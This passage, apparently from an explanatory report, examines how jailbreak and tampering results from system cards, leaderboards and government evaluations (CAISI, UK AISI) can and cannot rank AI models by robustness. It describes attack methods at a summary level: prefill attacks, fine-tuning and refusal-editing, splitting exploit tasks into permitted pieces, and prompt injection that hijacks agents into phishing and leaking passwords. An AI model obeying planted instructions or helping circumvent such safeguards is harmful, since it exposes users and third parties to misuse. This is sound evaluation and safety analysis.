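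Some of this gain may come from having more combinations to choose from. With one input attack held out, the remaining five can form 5 sets of four. Adding the six tampering attacks gives 330 sets, including the original 5, so the best result could not get worse. Che and colleagues suspect a bias in the other direction. Their input attacks resemble one another, so the known ones predict the held-out one unusually well, and tampering results might add more when an attack is unlike the known ones. Both biases are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them.

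Tampering results improve predictions only for the worst input attack. They did not consistently improve predictions of how well input attacks work on average. The results also generalized poorly to a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, so predictions for one set of questions may not hold for another.

Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and the five input attacks across the nine versions with different refusal training. With nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant by the usual test, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, most published rankings measure refusal, and nobody has good evidence that a tampering test predicts how models rank on refusal in chat.

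### Why a ceiling does not rank models

Assume that the fine-tuning rate is a reliable ceiling on chat attacks, and return to models A and B:

| | Best chat attack | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 95% |
| Model B | 12% | 60% |

The ceiling holds for both models, since each model's measured chat rate is below its ceiling. B ranks first by ceiling, but A ranks first by the chat attacks. The ceilings only limit how bad an undiscovered chat attack could be, so each model's true chat rate is somewhere between its measured rate and its ceiling. That range is 4% to 95% for A and 12% to 60% for B. The ranges overlap, so either model could be the safer one in chat.

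The ranges settle the ranking only when they don't overlap. A third model with a fine-tuning rate of 10% would be safer in chat than B, because its chat rate could be at most 10% and attackers have already achieved a higher chat rate against B.

This seldom happens in practice. Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods. If each method is given a range from its best input attack to its best tampering attack, the two ranges are separate in only 2 of the 28 pairs. TAR is the more robust method in both, by 2 or 3 points, but the TAR model could barely write. In the other 26 pairs the ranges overlap, so the tampering results don't show which method is more robust in chat.

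### Comparing a closed model with an open one

Suppose that B's developer publishes its weights, while A stays behind a chat product. A regulator who wants to know which release creates more risk should compare the models, each at the widest access anyone has to it. The figures are then 4% for A and 60% for B, and this comparison is fair because B's developer chose to publish the weights. Developers should therefore run tampering tests before an open release, though Che and colleagues note that Meta reportedly did not do so for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

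By contrast, a company choosing a model for its own customer service would run B on its own servers and its customers could only chat, so the relevant rate for B is 12%. B was tested without a filter, while A's 4% includes its provider's filter. The company should test B again behind whatever filter it plans to use, and may find that the gap disappears. If it wants to know which model refuses better without a filter, it needs A's provider to run the test, because only the provider can turn A's filter off.

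Success rates also don't account for how capable each model is or whether attackers can download it. A harmful answer from a less capable model may be less useful to an attacker, so a 60% success rate against a weak open model could be less dangerous than the same rate against a strong one. Once B is available to download, an attacker who finds A difficult can use B instead, so A's robustness then protects people mainly against misuse that needs A's extra ability.

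### One worst-case score or one score per tier

A tester could publish only the highest attack success rate for each model across the tiers its users can reach. This suits a cautious reader, because attackers will use whatever works best, and a developer can't use good results at several tiers to hide a bad one.

The drawback is that open-weight models get nearly equal worst-case scores. Those scores would not help a company choose which *TamperBench* model to host behind a chat window, even though the models differed a lot before tampering.

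Separate scores let readers find their own situation, and they make a reversal visible. They also let a marketing department quote only the best row. Empty cells are a further problem, because people can mistake a missing result for a good one. The table should distinguish access that nobody has from access that nobody tested. For A and the newly published B, it might look like this:

| Attacker's access | Model A (closed, chat only) | Model B (open weights) |
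|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4%, with filter | 12%, no filter |
| Prefill | Not offered | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning | Not offered; 95% in the developer's own test | 60% |
| Worst result at any tier people have | 4% | At least 60% |

The "at least" is needed because someone could still try prefills or a better fine-tuning attack on B. The last row is a fair summary for a regulator, but a host of B needs the first row. The table should also include a date, since a provider can add or remove prefill or fine-tuning access without changing the model.

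"Model A is more robust than model B" claims far more than these results support. A properly limited version would be:

In November 2026, attackers with only chat access and five attempts per request obtained harmful answers to 4% of 179 weapons-related requests from model A, which had its provider's filter running, and to 12% from model B, which had no filter. These results do not show which model is more robust to prefilling, fine-tuning or weight editing.

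The sentence is clumsy, and a headline will probably drop half of it. If only one qualification fits, it should be "against chat attacks", because the same two models rank in the opposite order in the fine-tuning results.

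## Reading comparisons in system cards and leaderboards

Many claims that one model is safer than another come from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. Google publishes model cards, which provide essential information about a model, including its known limitations and safety performance, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Google DeepMind puts the full results in separate safety reports, so a test missing from a model card may still be in the report.

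*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that an outside reader should be able to trace each safety claim to a measured behaviour. For a robustness claim, the reader needs to find the attacker's access, the number of attempts, the comparison models and whether the provider's filters were running.

Developers also revise cards after publication, so a quotation from one needs a date. OpenAI changed the card for GPT-6 Astra on three days in September 2026, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication because several figures were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The distinction matters because the two names refer to the same weights with different safeguards.

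### What recent cards tested

The comparisons below come from three system cards from September 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the card for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5.

| New model | Attacker's access | Attack and budget | Provider's filters | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Chat | Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Off | GPT-5.5 Thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol | Refuses more often |
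| GPT-6 Astra | Chat | Adaptive attacker over several turns, scored at different numbers of attempts | Off | Earlier OpenAI models | More robust |
| GPT-6 Astra | Text that an agent reads | Prompt injection, 15 attempts per scenario | On | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5% success, down from 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Chat | Automated cyber attacker, up to 400 calls, eight runs per model | On | Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 | Comparable to Fable 5 |
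| Claude Opus 5.5 | Chat | Jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards | On | Fable 5.1 | Comparable |

In every row, the developer compares a new model with its own earlier models, and the attacker can only supply text.

The budgets differ too much to compare results between rows. Anthropic's automated attacker learns when a filter has blocked it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal, such as copying data out of a test system. OpenAI's adaptive attacker also adjusts to the model's answers, but the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, where n is the attack budget. The pass rate cannot rise as n grows, so it is hard to interpret without knowing n.

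The cards for two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, had the same mismatch. VentureBeat compared them and found that Anthropic reported success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI used a different measure of jailbreak resistance.

Repeated findings that a new model is "comparable" to the previous one could hide a slow decline in robustness, since each drop may be within the noise even if the total drop is not. For example, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5, and then found Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's. An occasional comparison with a much older model would catch a slow decline. For the Fable 5.1 test, Anthropic did rerun all four models after changing the tasks and the grader.

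### Bare models and filtered products

OpenAI attacked Astra without the filters it uses in production, and says these results measure only one layer of its protection. In its cyber tests, Anthropic attacked Fable 5.1 with its filters running. Although both are chat tests, readers can't combine the results to rank Astra against Fable, because OpenAI tested the model alone and Anthropic tested the model with its filters.

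A score listed for a model with filters can partly reflect a different model. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. Anthropic included this fallback in its prompt injection tests, so Fable 5.1's scores on those tests partly measure the robustness of Opus 4.8.

The same issue arises with the newest pair. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model with different safeguards, so if Fable 5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than Mythos 5.2, the safeguards would explain the difference.

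Some results in a system card can't be used to rank models, because the testers attacked only one model. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to get working exploits for known software flaws. Its testers got none from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic concluded that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into pieces that were each allowed.

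In four of those ten sessions, the testers ended up with a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's definition gives zero successes, but a stricter judge might count four. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. That is plausible, but testing the weaker models alone would have settled the question.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1. The attacker obtained useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and for 2 of 100 questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

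### A reversal inside one system card

Anthropic tests its models in two setups, through the API with no system prompt and on its consumer site, claude.ai, with the site's system prompt. Neither setup includes the production filters. The requests are plain ones in seven languages, covering 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Anthropic reports the share of harmless responses, and subtracting it from 100% gives the share that were harmful:

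| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

Fable 5.1 is the least safe of the four models through the API but practically ties for first on claude.ai, where it ranks above Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Two of the six pairwise rankings therefore reverse, and in both setups the gap in each of these pairs is larger than the combined margins of error. Park and colleagues found that a system prompt could change the ranking of small, old models, and the same thing happens here with recent ones.

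The size of the API gap depends on how strictly the judge defines harm. Fable 5.1 scored worse than Opus 5 mostly because of requests about illegal substances. It tended to refuse the explicit request, then give related practical detail as advice on reducing harm. Anthropic grades this test conservatively and counted many such answers as harmful even when they discouraged drug use. Reasoning settings also differ, since Fable 5.1 always reasons, while results for models with optional reasoning are averaged across both modes.

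Neither column exactly describes a product that a company builds on the API with its own system prompt, so the company should rerun the test with that prompt.

The results for agents are weaker evidence of another reversal. Without production filters, Opus 5 ranked last of four models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refusing 83.6% of malicious requests while the others refused 90% to 91%. When the models controlled a computer, it ranked first, refusing 93.75% of harmful tasks while the others refused about 85%. But the first test has only 61 malicious prompts, and if those are treated as a random sample, the gap in that test is about one standard error.

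Table formatting can hide this kind of uncertainty. Anthropic prints the best score in bold without taking the margin of error into account, and says so below the tables. For example, in long conversations about child safety through the API, the five models' scores run from 84% to 89%, with margins of 3 to 6 points, so the model with the bold score isn't clearly the best.

### A possible reversal under prefill

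Claude Sonnet 5 may be more robust than Sonnet 4.6 at one tier of attacker access and less robust at another. In the June 2026 system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was more robust to misuse but slightly more susceptible to prefills and harmful system prompts. If the misuse measure mainly reflects chat attacks, the two models' ranking reverses when the attacker can prefill.

The summary calls the regressions minor, so the two models could easily be nearly tied. The difference also matters little to customers in practice, because Anthropic's service rejects prefills for both models. The result is still useful to readers of system cards because it shows that a new model can be better on "most" measures while doing worse on the measure for one kind of access.

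### Better than its predecessor, or better than a rival

A company can call a model "our most robust model" after testing only its own models. Calling it "the most robust model" also requires fair tests of rivals' models, with comparable filters and equal effort.

System cards are a poor source for the second kind of claim because two numbers in the same table may come from different setups. Anthropic generally takes figures for other developers' models from those developers or from public leaderboards, and only sometimes runs the tests itself.

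Scores may not be comparable even between two cards from the same company. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, so readers should generally not compare new scores with those in older cards. To see how much Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, a reader should use the Sol figure in Astra's card, not the one from Sol's launch.

It also helps to check which kind of safety a superlative describes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports "the best scores of any model to date" on the company's automated behavioural audit. The audit puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios, and much of it concerns what a model does on its own initiative, such as exceeding the limits it was given. But in the system card, Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5, when tested without production safeguards, refused malicious requests to agents at the lowest rate of the models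 it evaluated. A buyer who took the first result as a ranking of resistance to misuse could choose the wrong model.

### Rewriting one claim

OpenAI calls Astra "our most robust frontier model to date" across its two kinds of jailbreak test. The claim compares Astra only with other OpenAI models, and both tests used chat access with the production filters off.

The fixed prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had other models write them, with instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. This gives Astra an advantage that has nothing to do with robustness. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of a large pool of jailbreak prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that beat the old model, the old model will refuse none of them and the new model will refuse 90%, even though the two are equally robust.

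OpenAI's set can't be that extreme, since the older models still refused many of the prompts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Some of that 32.5-point difference may come from how the prompts were chosen, but we can't tell how much from the two percentages alone. OpenAI acknowledges that older models are expected to score lower. Testing both models on a second set of prompts, written to break Astra, would show whether Astra keeps its lead.

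OpenAI did address the separate problem that a model may have learned to resist one particular attacker. Because OpenAI had used some attackers to generate Astra's training data, it took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it had not used for training. The result on that half is better evidence about new attacks than the average over both halves.

The multi-turn test is stronger evidence. Its attackers respond to each model's answers, so every model faces attacks shaped partly by its own weaknesses. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training and says they were quite different from the ones it had trained against.

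A version of the claim that keeps to the tests would be:

In tests OpenAI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra resisted chat jailbreaks better than earlier OpenAI models when every model ran without production filters. One test used fixed prompts written to break the earlier models, and the other used attackers that adapted over several turns. These results do not show how Astra compares with other companies' models, or how well it resists prefilling, fine-tuning or weight editing.

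If there is room for only a few words, "more robust to chat jailbreaks than OpenAI's earlier models" keeps the two most important limits.

### Why developers test the access they sell

Anthropic says it ran its prompt injection tests on Fable 5.1 rather than Mythos 5.1 to measure what most users will experience, since Fable is the public version.

Developers don't apply the rule everywhere. OpenAI switches its filters off for many safety tests because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet its standard. Anthropic switches safeguards off when it measures how well a model can attack computer systems, partly because vetted customers can get a version without them and partly because the underlying ability matters most for assessing risk.

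Tests of a model as users experience it also don't cover theft of the model's weights, which developers guard against separately. For example, OpenAI judges that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety framework, and it encrypts the model's saved weights and restricts access to them.

### Testing an open-weight model before release

Developers of open-weight models can't use this justification for testing only chat access. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested what a capable attacker might do with its gpt-oss models before their release in August 2025.

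They used a method they called malicious fine-tuning to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they let the model browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

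The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. The researchers concluded that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to attackers but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

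This comparison goes further than a chat test because it covers fine-tuning access and includes rival models. But it ranks models by how much a determined attacker could do with them, not by how hard it is to remove their refusals. The result is therefore compatible with FAR.AI's finding that an edited copy of GPT-OSS-120B answered 98.3% of harmful requests. The comparison's conclusion also depended on which other models were available in 2025.

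Anthropic runs a similar kind of test on closed models. It uses "helpful-only" versions, which have had less training to refuse. In one test, such a version has to run a simulated influence campaign on social media, and graders score the campaign out of 32. The median scores in the hardest version of the test were:

| Helpful-only version | Discouraging voters | Inflaming social divisions |
|---|---|---|
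| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The finished versions refused these tasks. The scores give some idea of how useful stolen weights could be to an attacker who removed the refusals, and on this test Mythos 5.1 would be the most useful of the four. Anthropic cautions that Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum and that other Claude models played the people it was trying to influence, so the scores may not predict its effect on a real audience.

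The card for an open-weight release should report both how often the model complies after tampering and how capable it still is.

### What a rank on a leaderboard means

A leaderboard can avoid some of these problems by having one organisation test every model in the same way, but its rankings still apply only to the attack it uses.

Gray Swan runs public competitions, called arenas, in which people try to break AI systems, and reuses the attacks in its benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The benchmark version in Astra's card contains 1,810 selected attacks from the first two arenas of 2026, covering programming, computer use and other tools. Gray Swan estimates the probability that at least one attack succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts, then averages over the harmful behaviours the attackers were trying to cause. A high rank therefore means that an agent rarely obeyed hostile text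 planted in the material it read, not that the model refuses harmful requests from its own user.

Astra's improvement looks larger on OpenAI's internal test than in Gray Swan's results. With 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attack success rate fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a drop to about a third. On OpenAI's test, resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or to about an eighteenth. The internal test uses GPT-Red, the automated attacker behind the method OpenAI used to train Astra against prompt injection. That training may explain some of the larger improvement, although the two tests also count attempts differently.

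Anthropic says Fable 5.1 is the most robust of its models on Gray Swan's benchmark. Fable and Astra are easier to compare on a shared benchmark than through separate company tests. The comparison would still need the same attacks, the same number of attempts and a clear account of the filters, including how often Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades systems instead of ranking them. The first version, from December 2024, sends each system single messages that could lead to harmful answers, counts the answers that violate a written standard, and compares the count with that of a reference system built from open models. A system gets "Good" if it has between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference, so two systems with this grade can differ by a factor of three. The top grade, "Excellent", is for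 systems that violate the standard in fewer than 0.1% of answers. The grades cover chat access with no elaborate attack, so they are closer to the plain-request columns in earlier comparisons than to the jailbreak results.

HarmBench, which the Center for AI Safety and academic researchers published in 2024, is a set of harmful requests with a standard way of judging the answers. Researchers can use it with any level of attacker access, so a HarmBench rate is incomplete unless the attack is named. Editing the weights alone raised the rate for Kuo and colleagues' undefended Llama model from 7% to 97%.

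## Reading comparisons in government evaluations

Developers mostly compare a new model with their own older ones, but a government institute can attack several companies' models in the same test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes comparisons of named American and Chinese models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced systems but usually doesn't name them in its safeguard results.

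### DeepSeek against four American models

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three open-weight DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models are "far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks than U.S. models".

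CAISI also planted hostile instructions in material that agents read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that public jailbreak prompts had success rates of 95% to 100% on DeepSeek and 5% to 12% on the American models. She also writes that CAISI ran the models from local weights. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because the weights of the other three models are not public.

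The 86-point gap is far too wide for sampling error to explain, even if CAISI used only 30 requests. But the announcement gives only a combined figure of 8% for the American models, and it doesn't identify the judge or make clear whether that figure includes gpt-oss. Including gpt-oss matters because it is the only American model in the group that people can download.

For GPT-5 and Opus 4, the conclusion holds at other access tiers if the question is which release is riskier, because attackers can reach those two only through a provider, while anyone can tamper with a copy of R1-0528. Prefill attacks also provide some support. Huawei's researchers succeeded far less often with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with DeepSeek V3.2, though Anthropic's filters may have contributed to the difference. Nobody has published a comparison of GPT-5 or Opus 4 with DeepSeek's models after fine-tuning or editing.

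The gap between gpt-oss and R1-0528 largely disappears when the attacker has stronger access. In FAR.AI's prefill study, R1-0528 and the larger gpt-oss model, GPT-OSS-120B, were 53 points apart on plain weapons-related requests but less than 6 points apart under the best prefill strategy. On the broader StrongREJECT set, GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse than R1-0528 under prefill, but the difference could be due to chance.

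After FAR.AI's researchers edited refusal out of GPT-OSS-120B, it answered 98.3% of the weapons-related requests. They didn't edit R1-0528, but even if an edited copy answered every request, its rate would be only 1.7 points higher. So once an attacker edits the weights, R1-0528 can't be "far more susceptible" than GPT-OSS-120B on those requests.

### GLM-5.2 against filtered American products

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains a more detailed comparison. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and ran them on its own servers. It accessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 through APIs. The safeguard tests included no open-weight American model.

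| Test | Attack | Measure | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 malicious cyber requests | None, then the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Share of answers that model graders scored as fully compliant, and amount of relevant detail | Refused most requests, with and without a jailbreak |
| Sensitive biology questions | None, then a public jailbreak | The same | Complied more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones |
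| 10 exploit-development tasks | None | Messages completed before the model or its filter stopped, up to 300 | Never refused |
| Agent hijacking | Best of 31 public attacks | Share of scenarios in which the attack worked | Never hijacked |
| Agent hijacking | Automated attacker that adapts to each model | Success rate after each new attempt | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, fewer than the American ones |

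CAISI calls these results "mixed" and describes GLM-5.2 as "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated.

For the public hijacking attacks, CAISI chose the best attack on one set of scenarios and measured it on another. CAISI doesn't report such a split for the cyber jailbreaks. With only 30 requests, the best of 30 jailbreaks could score perhaps 36% by luck even if each had a true success rate of 20%. The small set also makes models hard to tell apart, since two with rates near 20% would have to differ by about 21 percentage points for the gap to reach two standard errors.

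The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's cyber answers less detailed. Counting only compliant answers would not have shown this, and could have made a jailbreak look more useful to an attacker than it was.

These tests used only text attacks. CAISI had full access to the weights of the three Chinese models, but it didn't test any model with its refusals removed. It warns in its summary that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent the safeguards, and it describes its results as a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse such a model. Comparing the lower bounds for two models doesn't show which would be safer after tampering.

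CAISI ran the American models with their providers' filters, including specialised classifiers where the developer had set them up, and ran the Chinese models without any filters. It did this to match what the public gets from each American provider and what someone gets by hosting an open model. The biology result is therefore a fair comparison of releases, but it doesn't show how much of the American lead comes from the models rather than the filters. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 could add a filter. CAISI tested only the downloaded weights, and it warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

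Judging by earlier versions, GLM-5.2's lead over the other Chinese models may partly hold under prefill attacks. In FAR.AI's tests, GLM-4.7 was safer than Kimi-K2-Thinking under the best prefill strategy on both sets of requests, but safer than DeepSeek-R1 on only one. When the attacker could use all 23 strategies, each of the three models answered at least 96% of the weapons-related requests. Nobody has published the same comparison for GLM-5.2.

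In its hijacking tests, CAISI hid the hostile text in emails, calendar events and documents. Sakib and colleagues found that moving an attack's text, unchanged, into a tool's description changed the order of almost half their pairs of models. GLM-5.2's perfect record against public attacks may therefore not extend to attacks through tool descriptions, even within the same tier.

### Exploit development with the filters off

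CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop exploits, but the capability tests in the same document make it doubtful that American models have better refusal training. For those tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outside filters but left their built-in safeguards active. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Opus 4.8 reached 38.1% of the milestones and GPT-5.5 reached 40.7%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

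The two American models evidently did a great deal of exploit development despite their built-in refusals. Attackers who stole their weights could run them without the filters and would get more help than GLM-5.2 can give. This isn't a clean reversal of the ranking, because the refusal test counts messages and the capability test counts milestones, which depend on skill as well as willingness.

The same caution applies to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two organizations found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. They ran the closed American models with outside filters off, and the most capable of those achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in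 none. The assessment includes no jailbreaks and doesn't compare how often the models refuse, so it provides evidence that Kimi K3 will help with such work but not that the American models would refuse it without their filters.

### How readers turn the reports into a ranking

CAISI's other reports on Chinese models contain even less about safeguards. The December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covers capability, political censorship and adoption, and compares gpt-oss only on capability and downloads. The 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost.

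FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards separately. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked direct requests, but attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, from weapons to terrorism. One of the attacks needs prefill access, so not all the results apply to chat. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged. The test covered only one model, so its results can't be used to rank DeepSeek against others.

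In August 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models and called the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak". Five reports fit that description: two on DeepSeek, two on Kimi and one on GLM-5.2. "Consistently" is too strong for the chat results, because only the 2025 DeepSeek report and the GLM-5.2 report compare models under jailbreaks, and GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. If "weak" means that an attacker with the weights can remove the safeguards, then gpt-oss's safeguards are weak too.

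Politicians drew broader conclusions from the DeepSeek report. CAISI's announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report shows "American AI dominates". According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking results are relevant to that bill if officials use DeepSeek's models as agents, but the jailbreak results matter less because they measure what happens when the user is the attacker.

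### The UK institute's stopwatch

UK AISI often measures how long a jailbreak takes to find instead of a success rate. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, experts attack each system until they find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. They have found one for every system tested. If every system eventually breaks, success rates are all close to 100%, but the hours of work needed can still differ between systems.

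For requests about biological misuse, one system took 10 minutes to break using a publicly known weakness. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Each figure comes from a single attack effort, so luck and the choice of expert could matter a lot. The attackers' growing experience probably doesn't explain the increase, since it should have made the later system quicker to break.

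UK AISI names neither system and says the report isn't meant to compare specific models or developers. The institute tests models through APIs, sometimes before release or with safeguards that differ from the public version's. It often has no access to fine-tuning, and acknowledges that its results may understate what a model can do.

The 40-fold difference may not hold if someone steals the weights. UK AISI credits recent progress to several layers of protection, including better safety training and separate systems that monitor conversations. Someone running a stolen copy could leave out the monitoring. No one has tested how much of the seven hours would then remain.

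Experts broke the safeguards of open-weight models far faster than those of well-defended closed systems, and about as fast as those of poorly defended ones. This part of the result should still hold when attackers use the widest access they have to each model, because they can also edit the weights of the open ones. UK AISI adds that developers can't repair a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

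A buyer can't use a model's general ability as a substitute for these tests. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, UK AISI found that scores on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models.

The institute has also tested the safeguards of a named model, GPT-5.5. Its researchers spent six hours developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI supplied the requests and that some involved agents working over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version. The six hours can't be ranked against the seven in the biology test because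 the requests were different and the experts may have been too.

Human hours may also become a poorer measure of the effort an attack requires. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, a jailbreak that once took an expert a working day might require mainly computing power.

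CAICT, a Chinese state research academy, also anonymised most of its results when it tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT rated nine models as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable". Readers can use these ratings to learn how common weak safeguards are, but they can't use them to choose a model.

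### When a prompt test is enough

Prompt tests suit government evaluators because staff can send the same requests and public jailbreaks to any model, including closed models whose weights they can't get, and repeat the test on the next release. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 results about a month after the model came out. The tests also show what an attacker with little skill can do, which is reasonable for a government to want to know.

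Failing a test that uses public jailbreaks is more informative than passing one. When a public jailbreak gets answers to 94% of requests, many people could repeat the attack immediately, but a model may resist 30 public jailbreaks simply because its developer trained it against them. CAISI concluded in its work on agent hijacking that evaluations need to adapt as systems learn to resist known attacks, and that repeated attempts may give more realistic results.

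A tampering test would probably find that most open-weight models end up close together. A careful reader would already expect this from CAISI's warning about self-hosting, but many people see only the headline comparison between countries. For them, the result would be useful because it would show that an American developer's name offers little protection once anyone can download the model.

CAISI could run a small version of this test with fairly little work, since it already hosts the Chinese models' weights and editing out refusals requires no training. Testing gpt-oss the same way would separate the effect of the developer's country from the effect of open weights and missing filters. Reporting results for the American closed models with and without filters would show how much of their lead comes from the filters.

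### Official advice on access

The UK institute's advice is more demanding than CAISI's practice. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) explains that testers who only send inputs and read outputs can't assess the risks of modifying a model. It recommends audits with full access and calls testing a model's worst-case capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases".

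This is advice from the institute's technical researchers about what a tampered model can do, and a developer could follow it without measuring how hard the refusals were to remove. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy, recommends testing a model's resistance to "abliteration", or editing the model to remove its refusals, before an open release. It also recommends putting obligations on companies that host models for others.

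It is harder to tell what the US government expects. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it requires anything beyond prompts. In *What Frontier Agents Do When the Guardrails Come Off*, newsletter writer ajsai reports that advisers told developers on August 4 that the review would exclude open-weight models. If that account is right, the review will not cover the models that are easiest to tamper with.
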